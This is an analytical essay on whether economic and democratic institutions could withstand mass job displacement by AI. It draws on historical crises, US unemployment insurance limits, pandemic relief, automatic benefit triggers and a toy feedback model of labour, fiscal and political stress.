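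The socialist PASOK and the conservative New Democracy had dominated Greek politics since military rule ended in 1974. PASOK's share of the vote fell from 44 percent in 2009 to 13 percent in May 2012. No party got more than 19 percent in that election, as Mavris notes in *Greece's Austerity Election*, and Greeks had to vote again six weeks later. The old rivals then governed together. In 2015 SYRIZA, a radical-left party that had promised to end austerity, formed a coalition with a nationalist party. That summer, 61 percent of voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum, but the government accepted similar terms within days.

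Greece's neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn won about 7 percent of the vote in 2012. Police arrested its leaders the following year, and a court eventually convicted them of running a criminal organisation. Judges also ruled against the government, for example by striking down pension cuts in 2015. According to *Greece*, in South European Society and Politics, repeat elections and coalitions became normal until one party won a majority in 2019 for the first time in a decade.

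### What separated breakdown from survival

The freedom to set monetary policy seems to have affected how long a slump lasted more than whether democracy survived it. The United States began to recover soon after it left the gold standard, and Argentina within a year of dropping its peg to the dollar. Staying in the euro made Greece's recovery very slow, but its elections continued as normal.

Foreign loans allowed the Greek state to keep paying pensions, though it cut them. Germany and Argentina both lost access to new loans, but only Germany lost its democracy. The survival of Argentina's democracy is particularly hard to reconcile with the view that outside help is essential, because Levitsky and Murillo found that the US government did virtually nothing to support it in the worst months.

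The age of a democracy fits the outcomes a little better. Germany's was 11 years old when its last majority government fell, Argentina's 18, Greece's 36 and America's well over a century. But the seven-year gap between Germany and Argentina is weak evidence, and Argentina's earlier democracies had repeatedly ended in coups. Rich democracies are also said to survive such shocks, which might explain Greece's outcome but explains Argentina's less well.

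The cases differ most clearly in whether parties were willing to share power. Germany's coalition broke up over unemployment benefits. Swedish parties formed an alliance to pay for public works. In Greece, PASOK and New Democracy governed together after decades as rivals, and in Argentina the defeated Radicals helped elect a Peronist president. The United States didn't need a coalition because one party had a majority.

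This willingness to cooperate probably matters most early on. After July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in the German parliament, so the democratic parties could not have formed a majority even if they had all agreed. Parties may also cooperate partly because the threat they face is weaker, since an extreme party with 7 percent of the vote is easier to work around than one with 37 percent.

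Four cases are too few to show which of these differences was decisive, because there are at least as many possible explanations as countries. Historians study these crises because they were severe. Slumps that led only to late budgets and an ordinary change of government attract less attention, which makes breakdown seem more common than it is.

AI displacement could also differ from all four cases. In each of them, output fell along with employment, and employers needed workers again once demand recovered. A country whose output rose while jobs disappeared would have more income to share than Germany or Greece had.

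### When output grew and wages lagged

The nearest precedent for such a country is Britain during the Engels' pause, a period named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Real wages then grew faster than output per worker for the rest of the century.

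If both figures are right, workers' share of Britain's national income fell by nearly a quarter over sixty years, for example from 60 percent to 46 percent. In the extreme scenario by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, AI causes a fall of about that size in about four years, by 2030.

Historians disagree about how large the pause was. Allen's 12 percent relies on wage and price data compiled by Charles Feinstein. Gregory Clark used different prices and found considerably faster growth in real wages, which would make the pause much smaller. Allen then re-examined the prices and got a result close to Feinstein's. Even if Allen is right, machines were not the only cause. Long wars with France, poor harvests and rapid population growth also held down living standards. Some workers did much worse than the average. Handloom weavers, whose work moved to power looms, saw their earnings fall by more than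 half between about 1805 and the 1830s.

Britain's main institutions kept working throughout. Parliament met, the courts sat, and the government honoured a debt of roughly twice GDP after 1815. The government also used force to keep order, sending thousands of soldiers against the Luddites. In Manchester in 1819, cavalry charged a crowd demanding political reform and killed more than a dozen people. Most workers had no vote, so their anger could not split Parliament as it might today.

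The British treasury was also less exposed to low wages than a modern one. It raised most of its revenue from customs duties and taxes on goods such as beer, tea and sugar, so that revenue could grow with trade and population even while wages lagged behind output.

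## What must hold for institutions to absorb the disruption

There are good reasons to expect today's institutions to cope with AI. Britain's institutions survived decades of lagging wages, and rich democracies have almost never become dictatorships. Companies usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, and new kinds of work have kept appearing as old ones vanished. If spending falls anyway, benefits and central banks can support it. Governments found enormous sums within weeks in 2020, and an economy that AI makes richer can better afford the cost.

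Not all of this has to be true at once. If companies adopt AI slowly enough, for example, nobody will need an emergency programme.

People who doubt this case mostly accept the same facts about the present. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to map the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about AI and jobs differ mainly over causes and forecasts. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will go to a few people, whether displacement will correct itself without government action, and how much disruption is worth accepting.

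### Companies adopt AI slowly

The best-known defenders of this assumption are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compared AI with electricity and the internet and expected its economic effects to take decades.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) doesn't predict that AI progress will stop, but argues that AI changes the economy only after people have learned to use it and firms and laws have adapted. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after ChatGPT got its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

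Software is the hardest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because AI is good at programming and few regulations slow its use. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they argue that engineers also decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for it, and that AI has sped up only the writing of code. In a study of 100,000 developers that they cite, AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30 percent. The number of US software engineers is still growing, though Federal Reserve economists estimate that growth is about 3 percentage points a year lower than it would be without AI.

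These figures are less reassuring than they look. A shortfall of 3 points a year adds up to about 14 percent after five years. If the same shortfall occurred across a fifth of all jobs, total employment would be nearly 3 percent lower, even without a wave of layoffs. If the same staff can produce 30 percent more releases, a firm that wants no extra releases needs 23 percent fewer developers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people buy far more software when it gets cheaper. That has been true since the 1950s, but demand for tax preparation or insurance claims processing may not grow much when they get cheaper.

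Executives can also cut jobs before AI is able to do the work. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 percent of executives had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2 percent had made them because of AI they already used. Some of those firms were probably short of money and blamed AI because it sounded better. The others acted on a forecast, so even if adoption is slow, workers can lose their jobs because their employer expects it to be fast.

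The assumption would fail if companies let AI make the decisions as well as write the code. Narayanan and Kapoor think law and professional norms can keep people accountable, but a firm might need only one accountable engineer where it used to employ five. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly.

AI that improves itself would be an even harder test. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, but they thought researchers were nowhere near it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a conference the following summer to take self-improvement seriously, though he still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He is probably right, since firms need time to reorganise. But displacement over three years, though not sudden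 in his sense, would still be very fast for a pension system.

### New work appears in time

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would lead to a 15-hour working week within a century. Citadel Securities cited this prediction in its reply to the Citrini scenario, as Lichtenberg reports. Productivity rose as Keynes expected, but people began to want new things, and others found work providing them.

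David Autor and his colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that didn't exist in 1940.

That took 78 years. At a steady pace, about 1.2 percent of employment would have moved into new kinds of job each year, or 6 percent in five years. If AI displaced a tenth of workers in five years, new work would have to appear much faster than it did in the 20th century to employ them all. Displaced workers can also take existing jobs. US employers hire roughly five million people a month, though most of them replace someone who left.

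The creation of new tasks had also fallen behind automation before language models arrived. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) estimated that automation reduced US demand for labour by 0.48 percent a year between 1947 and 1987, while new tasks increased it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70 percent a year and new tasks increased it by only 0.35 percent. Employment kept growing anyway, partly because a richer economy needed more of the work that people still did.

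Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory relies on people being better than machines at new tasks, at least for a while. This was a safe assumption when engineers had to design a machine for each task. But a general-purpose AI system might learn a new task as quickly as a person could. New tasks would then still appear, but many would not become jobs for people. It is too early to tell from the evidence, because few of the jobs AI may have created are more than a year or two old.

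### Benefits and central banks replace lost spending

Fornaro and Wolf in their model and Citadel in its reply both assume that something will support demand while workers adjust. In the US, the main programme for people who lose their jobs is unemployment insurance, which each state runs under its own rules. It works reasonably well for people on modest pay. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S* (2026), benefits replaced an average of between 43 percent (Louisiana) and 67 percent (Hawaii) of former pay from 1996 to 2016.

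But every state limits the weekly payment, so benefits replace little of a high salary. The table applies the limits in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026) to someone like the product manager in the Citrini scenario, who earned $180,000 a year, or about $3,460 a week. It leaves out extra payments for children.

| State | Maximum weekly benefit | Share of her salary | Maximum period | Most she could collect |
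|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | $1,152 | 33 percent | 26 weeks | $29,950 |
| New York | $869 | 25 percent | 26 weeks | $22,600 |
| California | $450 | 13 percent | 26 weeks | $11,700 |
| Mississippi | $235 | 7 percent | 26 weeks | $6,100 |
| Florida | $275 | 8 percent | 12 weeks | $3,300 |

Many of the software workers whom AI might displace live in California. If one who earned $180,000 a year were out of work for two years, unemployment benefits would pay her $450 a week for 26 weeks. That would replace 6.5 percent of her lost salary in the first year and nothing in the second. The weekly benefit might cover her food, but it wouldn't cover a mortgage she took out on her old salary.

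Benefit limits also affect middle-income workers. The Niskanen Center's *Establishing Unemployment Insurance as a True Worker Benefit* compares two workers who each earned $50,000, one in Nevada and one in Arizona. Unemployment insurance replaces 52 percent of the Nevada worker's pay but only 33 percent of the Arizona worker's, because Arizona caps benefits at $320 a week.

Many unemployed people get no unemployment benefits. The St. Louis Fed found that the share who qualified ranged from 31 percent in Alaska to 70 percent in New Hampshire, and some of those who qualify never apply. Graduates who can't find a first job usually don't qualify, and neither do most freelancers. NELP, a group that campaigns for workers' rights, reports in *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) that the number of people on benefits in Florida fell by 12.8 percent during 2025, even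 though the state's unemployment rate rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent.

The tax system gives high earners a larger cushion. At the average federal rate for the top fifth of households, the product manager would stop paying about $46,000 a year in tax, four times what California would pay her in unemployment benefits. But the government would lose that $46,000 in revenue. Her household can absorb the shock only because the Treasury takes on part of it, so automatic stabilisers work for as long as the government can borrow.

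States have to borrow too when their unemployment benefit funds run out. New York owed the federal government about $7 billion, and employers paid a yearly surcharge on the debt until the state cleared it in 2025, according to JD Supra's *New York State Drastically Increases the Maximum Weekly Unemployment Insurance Benefit*. The state raised its maximum weekly benefit to $869 at about the same time.

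Central banks have more power over total spending, but that power has limits too. Between September 2007 and December 2008, the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 5.25 percent almost to zero, and unemployment still climbed to 10 percent in October 2009. It also bought bonds to push down long-term rates. Those tools would probably be enough if AI displaced a few percent of workers. They would work less well if inflation were already high, or if lenders feared that the central bank was printing money to pay the government's bills.

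### Growth pays for the support

ITIF and Tabarrok expect a larger economy to make the problem affordable, and the 30-year projections by Dynan and colleagues give this some support. But that requires the government to collect part of the gains, and most of the gains may go to owners of capital, whom it taxes lightly.

Suppose workers earn 60 percent of GDP and AI displaces a tenth of them. Suppose AI also makes GDP 9 percent larger, as it does after ten years in Dynan and colleagues' most disruptive scenario. Owners then receive extra income worth 15 percent of the original GDP, with 9 percent coming from growth and 6 percent from what used to be wages. The US government loses wage taxes worth 1.1 percent of GDP, and spends another 1.6 percent if it pays each of the 17 million displaced workers $30,000 a year.

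If the government taxes capital owners' extra income at 15 percent, it ends up about half a percent of GDP short. At 25.9 percent, it can pay for everything and have more than 1 percent of GDP left over. Growth can therefore pay for generous support, but probably not at the tax rates that capital owners pay now.

The order of events also matters. If the job losses take five years and GDP is only 4 percent larger by then, the shortfall at the lower tax rate is 1.2 percent of GDP, and even the higher rate raises slightly less than the cost. The government would have to borrow against growth that hadn't happened yet. Lenders might well agree, as they do in most recessions.

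AI companies have started to accept the principle that they should contribute to public budgets. Anthropic wrote in its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share". For the most severe disruption, it named possible taxes on capital gains, consumption and AI use, but said it was not yet ready to advocate any of them. As an AI company, it has an obvious interest in whether such taxes are adopted.

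### Governments act fast in an emergency

In March 2020, new US unemployment claims jumped from 211,000 a week to several million. Congress passed the CARES Act, worth about $2.2 trillion, within two weeks of the president declaring a national emergency. The Senate approved it 96 to 0. The law added $600 a week to unemployment benefits, extended how long they lasted, and covered freelancers and others who normally don't qualify.

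The US pandemic unemployment programmes are the best evidence that a divided country can respond on the necessary scale. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, calculates that they eventually paid $850 billion to 53 million people. The share of unemployed people who received benefits rose to as much as 88 percent, according to Equitable Growth, a research organisation, though in Florida it was only 25 percent.

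The agreement lasted about four months. Congress let the $600 payment lapse in July 2020. In August President Trump announced a smaller replacement without Congress, but its money ran out on 5 September, by which time fewer than half the states had set it up. In October the House passed a $2.2 trillion package, the White House offered $1.8 trillion, and the Republican leader in the Senate wanted $500 billion. Congress settled on about $900 billion in December, with $300 a week instead of $600. The next extension, in March 2021, passed with no Republican votes. Two months later Montana announced that it would end the extra benefits early, and about half the states did the same.

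The laws were also hard to carry out. Evermore, who favours a thorough reform of unemployment insurance, writes that almost every state's computers crashed under the claims in April 2020. By May, criminal gangs were filing so many false claims that some states stopped all payments for a time. When Congress renewed benefits at the last moment in December, payments paused again while the states reprogrammed their systems.

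European governments also moved quickly. On 20 March 2020, Britain announced that it would pay 80 percent of furloughed workers' wages, up to £2,500 a month. The scheme covered more than 11 million jobs over its lifetime and cost about £70 billion. It preserved jobs that would exist again after the lockdowns, so it would be much less suitable for workers whose jobs have been automated. The European Union's leaders agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund in July 2020, but governments did not receive the first large payments until the summer of 2021.

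The pandemic made agreement easier because it was sudden and everyone could see it, hardly anyone blamed the unemployed, and most people expected the need for help to end. Job losses from AI could build up over several years, with some voters getting richer from them and economists disagreeing about the cause. New York already asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI played a part. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had reported that it had, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. A legislature could argue for years about whether AI caused almost none of the other layoffs or companies hadn't admitted its role.

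The surge in Chinese imports after 2000 is a better guide to how governments treat a slow, disputed shock. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) estimated that each extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced an area's wage income by about $550 a year per working-age adult, while government payments rose by only about $58 per person. Just 23 cents of that $58 came from the programme Congress had designed for workers displaced by trade, and Congress passed no emergency law. If AI displaced people at a similar pace, the response might be just as weak, although the damage in any one year would be smaller than in a sudden shock.

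If many large firms laid off workers within the same few months, the shock would look more like March 2020 and would probably unite Congress for a while. Losses spread over two or three years might be the worst pace politically, because new work would have too little time to appear and no single month would be bad enough to force both parties to act.

### Rich democracies rarely collapse

In *Modernization*, Przeworski and Limongi (1997) examined democracies around the world between 1950 and 1990. Thirty-two of them spent a combined 736 years with income per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, and none fell while above it. More than half of the poorer democracies fell. The $6,055 threshold is roughly $18,000 in today's money, and the US and western Europe are far above it.

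This is strong evidence, but it doesn't reduce the risk to zero. When something hasn't happened in *n* trials, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. Here that limit is 0.4 percent a year, or 2 percent for a given country over five years. The true risk could be far lower. But the calculation treats each year as a separate trial, and few of those years included anything like the loss of a tenth of all jobs.

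Przeworski later proposed that the pattern holds because people who lose an election in a rich country have too much to lose from fighting the result. If so, the protection depends on how much most people have. Average income could be a misleading measure of that, because GDP per person could rise with AI while many voters became poorer.

Democracies can also decay without collapsing. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) showed that open coups had become rarer, while elected leaders more often weakened courts, the press and electoral rules step by step. Viktor Orbán's government did this in Hungary after 2010, when the country was well above Przeworski and Limongi's income line. V-Dem, a Swedish institute that rates political systems, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy in 2020.

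Other institutions can fail even when democracy is secure. Greece held free elections during the years when its treasury missed a payment and its banks closed. The evidence from rich democracies is therefore a reason to doubt the most extreme outcome, the collapse of democracy, but a much weaker reason to doubt that there could be missed benefits, late budgets or a banking crisis.

### How the safeguards depend on one another

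Several of these safeguards need something that another one has to provide.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | People who still make decisions and answer for them | Liability and professional rules that legislators keep in force |
| New work | Time, and customers with money to spend | Slow adoption, benefits and central banks |
| Benefits and central banks | Borrowing capacity and moderate inflation | Growth, and new laws once regular benefits run out |
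| Growth that pays for support | Taxes on profits or consumption | Legislation, and total spending that holds up |
| Emergency action | Agreement between parties, and agencies that can pay | A visible shock, and lenders' confidence |
| Stable democracy | Parties that accept defeat | Income gains that reach most voters |

Nearly every row includes some form of legislation, so a long budget deadlock could weaken several safeguards at once, even if each looked sound on its own.

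For example, suppose that longer benefits, new taxes and an emergency law each have a 90 percent chance of working, and that any one would be enough. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail one time in a thousand. But if each needs a vote in the same legislature, and there is a 10 percent chance that the legislature can't pass anything, all three fail at least one time in ten. Regular unemployment benefits and interest rate cuts don't need a vote there, so the actual risk is lower, at least for the first six months.

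Optimists can fairly reply that the same connections also spread the benefits of early support. It keeps people spending, which protects other workers' jobs and government revenue and helps new work appear faster. It also helps borrowers pay their mortgages, which protects the banks. If Fetzer's interpretation of British austerity is right, early support also makes people less likely to back radical parties, which makes the next budget easier to pass.

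The pandemic fits this reply well. It was one of the largest economic shocks in a century, yet no chain of institutional failures followed. US unemployment fell from nearly 15 percent in April 2020 to 3.9 percent at the end of 2021, much faster than after 2008, and tax revenue recovered with it. Much of that recovery came from businesses reopening, and generous spending probably contributed to inflation, which peaked at 9 percent in 2022.

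The timing of support may determine whether the links between households, lenders and public budgets spread the harm or limit it. If a payment arrives before a family falls behind on its mortgage, it protects the family, the lender and the tax base. Six months later, the same payment may only slow a foreclosure. Measures that start without a new vote are valuable because they can deliver support sooner.

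### Measures agreed in advance

The US has had such a measure since 1970, the Extended Benefits programme, which adds 13 to 20 weeks of unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is high. According to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, the programme has played so small a part in recessions that Congress has passed temporary expansions nine times. The paper blames the rules that determine when the extra payments start.

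In every state, extended unemployment benefits start when at least 5 percent of insured workers are receiving benefits and that share is at least 1.2 times its average for the same season in the previous two years. States may add a more generous rule based on the ordinary unemployment rate. Because the 5 percent threshold counts only people who already receive benefits, a state that makes benefits hard to get also makes the extension less likely. In Florida, the number of people receiving benefits fell in 2025.

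The comparison with earlier years works even less well when displacement lasts. Suppose the share of insured workers on benefits jumps from 2 percent to 6 percent and stays there. The share is three times the earlier average in the first year and one and a half times in the second. In the third year it equals the average, so the extra weeks stop even though just as many people are out of work.

Other triggers have a similar weakness. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatic payments to households when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. This trigger would detect an ordinary recession quickly. But if AI raised unemployment by a steady 0.4 points a year, from 4 percent to 6 percent over five years, the payments would never start.

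The trigger for payments during AI displacement should include a fixed level of unemployment, and payments should continue for as long as unemployment stays above it. The trigger should also use the share of people who have jobs, because graduates who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Both measures would still miss people who accept much lower pay. Anthropic suggests using the unemployment rate as the main trigger and also watching wages, underemployment and labour's share of income.

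Anthropic would match the response to three levels of unemployment: about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks. At about 5 percent, it would prepare training and savings accounts. At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits, pay people who had exhausted them, and support rules that slow displacement. US unemployment has reached 10 percent only three times since the Second World War, so a government that waited for that figure would probably act too late. A threshold of 6 or 7 percent would be safer, though it would trigger some payments during ordinary recessions.

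Paying $500 a week for an extra half-year to 3.4 million people, or 2 percent of the US labour force, would cost about $44 billion. That is only 0.14 percent of GDP, and the federal government could borrow it even in a bad year. A similar rule could send money to states when their unemployment rises, so they wouldn't have to cut services to balance their budgets. Jason Furman and two colleagues proposed such a rule for states' health programmes in 2019.

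Some politicians want a trigger tied to AI itself. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar's proposed AI tax would fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. The tax would at least settle in advance who pays, but someone would have to decide whether AI was the cause, and New York's checkbox suggests that would be hard. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* calls instead for repairing ordinary unemployment insurance, which can help people however they lost their jobs. That repair would have to include raising the weekly limits, because automatically extending benefits of $450 a week still wouldn't replace much of a programmer's spending.

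Automatic rules also need agreement, but before the crisis, when nobody knows exactly who will lose. A later Congress could repeal them, but that would require a majority, so deadlock would keep the payments going. The payments would be less secure if states could refuse to take part, as many did in 2021.

The agencies must also be able to make the payments. Evermore reports that in 2023 Congress halved the funding for improving state unemployment systems, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back money that had already reached the states.

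## How the combined loop can be modelled

Most models of AI and jobs cover only part of the loop. Falk and Tsoukalas connect automation to demand, Chen adds household debt, and Dynan and colleagues take job losses as given and calculate the effect on public debt. None of these models includes the step from a deadlocked legislature to further job losses. The very small model below does. Its numbers are invented, but it shows why the strength of the whole loop is so hard to judge from its parts.

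### Three kinds of stress

Let *U* be stress in the labour market, *F* stress in public finances and *P* stress in politics. Zero means normal, and the units have no meaning outside the example. Left alone, each kind of stress loses half its value every period. The links between them add the rest:

next *U* = 0.5*U* + 0.2*P* + new job losses

next *F* = 0.5*F* + 0.4*U* + 0.3*P*

next *P* = 0.5*P* + 0.3*U* + 0.3*F*

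A unit of labour stress adds 0.4 to fiscal stress and 0.3 to political stress in the next period. Fiscal stress rises because people without wages pay less tax. A unit of political stress adds 0.2 to labour stress, because help arrives late and nervous firms hire fewer people.

Without the links, a single round of job losses would halve in one period. With them, once the stress has spread to all three areas, it shrinks by only about 5 percent a period and takes about 14 periods to halve. The system's largest eigenvalue, the number that multiplies the slowest-fading pattern of stress each period, is about 0.95. As with loop gain, stress fades if this number is below 1 and grows without limit if it is above 1.

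To represent displacement by AI, which would be a lasting shock, suppose that it adds one unit of labour stress every period.

| | *U* | *F* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No links, after 5 periods | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| With links, after 5 periods | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| With links, after 10 periods | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| With links, after 20 periods | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| No links, final level | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
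| With links, final level | 6.2 | 11.2 | 10.4 |

The links triple the final stress in the labour market, which corresponds to a loop gain of about 0.68. But if a period is a year, the early 2030s are only about five periods away, and by then labour stress is barely higher than it would be without the links. Nearly all the extra damage is in budgets and politics, so someone who watched only the unemployment rate would conclude that there was no loop.

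The final levels are very sensitive to the strength of the links. *U* ends at 3.8 if all five cross-effects are 10 percent weaker and at 61 if they are 10 percent stronger. At about 11 percent stronger, the system becomes explosive. The example also leaves out any direct effect of budget cuts on jobs, although governments that cut spending often lay people off. Adding that effect at a strength of only 0.1 would also make the system explosive.

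Removing any one of the five links lowers the final value of *U* from 6.2 to between 2 and 3.5. A government that couldn't stop displacement could therefore still prevent much of the harm, for example by keeping budget disputes from delaying benefits.

### Thresholds, benefits and delays

The strength of real links probably varies with the level of stress. Suppose the legislature functions while *P* is below 3 but deadlocks above that, so the effect of politics on jobs doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. After a lasting shock of 0.25, the system settles with *P* at 2.6. Doubling the shock to 0.5 takes *P* past 3 in the 19th period, after which stress never stops growing.

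A threshold can help too, as in March 2020, when a severe enough emergency briefly ended the deadlock in Congress.

Unemployment benefits are a balancing loop. In the original example without a threshold, suppose that benefits remove an extra tenth of labour stress each period and add the same amount to fiscal stress, because the government pays for them. *U* then ends at 4.4 instead of 6.2. *F* also ends lower, at 9.4 instead of 11.2, because the reduction in labour stress saves the budget more than the benefits cost. With weaker links, the benefits would cost more than they saved, so the example doesn't prove that support pays for itself.

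When every link reinforces the others, delays change how long the process takes, but not where it ends or whether it explodes. They become dangerous when there is a threshold. With a lasting shock of 0.35 and the threshold at 3, *P* would settle at 2.9 if benefits were in place from the start. Without them, it passes 3 in the 37th period. If the government introduces the same benefits after that, they are too late, because with the link at double strength stress keeps growing anyway. (A late response can also overshoot, for example by adding to inflation once people have gone back to work.)

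### Jobs

Economists have much more detailed models of how displaced workers find jobs. Some are agent-based models, which simulate many people or firms following simple rules and add up what they do. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues built one in *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) around a network of occupations, based on how likely workers are to move from each occupation to each of the others. They then applied a scenario by Frey and Osborne, who are known for their 2013 estimates of which jobs computers could take over.

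In the model, unemployment rose substantially for about a decade. Because people can't move freely between occupations, it was roughly 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, for example 10 percent instead of 8. The network of possible job moves also changed who was at risk. Childcare workers could face more unemployment than statistical technicians, whose work is easier to automate, once the model accounts for where demand shifts and which jobs people can move to.

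This kind of effect matters politically because it changes which voters are hurt, and a simple average would miss it. The decade is a less useful number because it comes from estimates made long before language models, when office work that required a degree looked fairly safe.

The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues are more recent but have only two groups of workers, those in cognitive occupations and everyone else. US unemployment at the start of 2030 is 3.9 percent in their modest scenario, 4.6 percent in the substantial one and 11.9 percent in the extreme one. The results depend heavily on how easily people can change occupation. In past data, 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive work. For the extreme scenario, the economists assume that looking for work in the other group is only about a quarter as effective as it used to be. They had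 to choose that figure themselves because AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to measure it.

They also leave out politics, financial disruption and any fall in demand that would lead to more job losses. Their 11.9 percent is therefore the kind of shock that could start the loop, and does not measure how much the loop would add.

### Money

Stock-flow models add a complete set of accounts, which the labour models lack. They record every payment as somebody else's income and every debt as somebody else's asset, so the accounts don't balance if a modeller forgets where some money went.

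This discipline helps check the idea of "Ghost GDP". Suppose that firms cut wages by $100 billion, workers spend 90 percent of their pay, and owners spend 40 percent of their profits. Workers then buy $90 billion less, which reduces profits and leaves owners with less to spend than they expected. In total, sales fall by $83 billion and profits rise by only $17 billion, so firms as a group keep about a sixth of the saving they expected. But if somebody else spends an extra $50 billion, perhaps on data centres, sales don't fall at all and firms keep the full $100 billion.

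The accounts show which combinations are possible, but not how people will behave. The method's best-known success is a 1999 warning by the British economist Wynne Godley that US growth relied on private borrowing that couldn't keep rising. He was right about the weakness, but the big crisis came almost a decade later, so a finance ministry could have ignored him for several budgets without appearing to be wrong.

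The Predistribution Initiative (PDI), which campaigns for broader ownership of companies, tried to model the cost of the whole financial chain. According to ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*, PDI started the project because Amodei's forecast of fast growth with 10–20 percent unemployment seemed impossible to it. PDI couldn't see who would buy the output. It built the model with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and the model covers only the United States.

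PDI's *Modeling ghost GDP* has four scenarios, with unemployment of 4.4, 10, 15 and 20 percent. In the mildest, there are no net job losses, but about 16 million people move into insecure jobs.

| | Mildest scenario | Harshest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (assumed) | 4.4 percent | 20 percent |
| Fall in GDP | 1.0 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Household defaults | $133–153 billion | $731–963 billion |
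| Fall in share prices | 20–25 percent | 83–96 percent |
| Fall in federal revenue | 2.6 percent | 17.4 percent |
| Total "value at risk" | $15–18 trillion | $62–72 trillion |

The revenue figures are believable. A rise in unemployment from 4.4 to 20 percent means about 16 percent fewer people at work. If taxes on wages bring in two-thirds of federal revenue, that drop alone would cut revenue by about 11 percent.

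The falls in share prices are much harder to accept. US shares lost almost 90 percent of their value between 1929 and 1932, when output fell more than twice as far as in PDI's harshest scenario. Falling share prices make up at least nine-tenths of the headline total, so if they are wrong, the total is wrong too. PDI mentions a fiscal "doom loop" as a risk, but its stress test fixes the unemployment rate in each scenario in advance, so losses can't lead to further layoffs.

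The Korinek and PDI models differ even on whether output rises or falls. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, with unemployment at 11.9 percent. In the PDI model, GDP falls in every scenario. The Korinek model leaves out the loss of demand, which is the main focus of the PDI model.

### Turchin's index of political stress

Politics is the hardest part to put into equations. The most ambitious attempt is structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed to explain revolutions and Peter Turchin turned into a mathematical model. Turchin's *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* sets out the framework, and *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) checks a forecast made with it. Turchin and Korotayev compare political violence to an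 earthquake because nobody can predict the trigger, but the pressure builds up slowly enough to measure.

Their index multiplies three components:

political stress = mass mobilisation × elite competition × fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation rises when wages fall relative to GDP per head, and when more people live in cities or are in their twenties. Elite competition rises when more people belong to the elite or want to, and when each of them earns less. Fiscal distress is public debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. The index multiplies these three components, so doubling all of them raises it eightfold, and a country with almost no debt scores low even if its people are very angry.

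In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that instability would grow in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Riots and protests had been declining for decades, so he was predicting a reversal. Turchin and Korotayev found that anti-government demonstrations and riots then rose about tenfold in the United States and Britain, with similar increases in France, Italy and Spain.

Few forecasts of this kind have done as well, but the result is weaker evidence about institutional failure. After 2010, peaceful demonstrations in the United States were about five times as common as riots, and a country can have many demonstrations while its government still pays its bills. Turchin and Korotayev left out government crises and revolutions because established democracies have too few of them to analyse. They also had no full model for France, Italy or Spain, so the increases there could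 reflect something outside the theory, such as phones making protests easier to organise.

Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) later reviewed the whole field in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*. They counted 35 works mainly about the theory, only two of which were meant to test it. In one, Turchin and Korotayev assessed their own forecast. In the other, *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, Georgescu (2023) found that the theory's predictions fail for the modern United States.

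According to the theory, relative wages fall because there are too many workers, but Georgescu cites estimates that labour supply explains only about 11 percent of the variation in US wage changes between 1980 and 2016, while automation explains 63 percent. The theory also predicts that elite incomes rise and then fall as more people compete for top positions, but they kept rising. The income of new law graduates dropped to 75 percent of its pre-crisis level in 2011, then climbed to 154 percent of that level by 2019. Georgescu accepts that the theory works better for pre-industrial societies.

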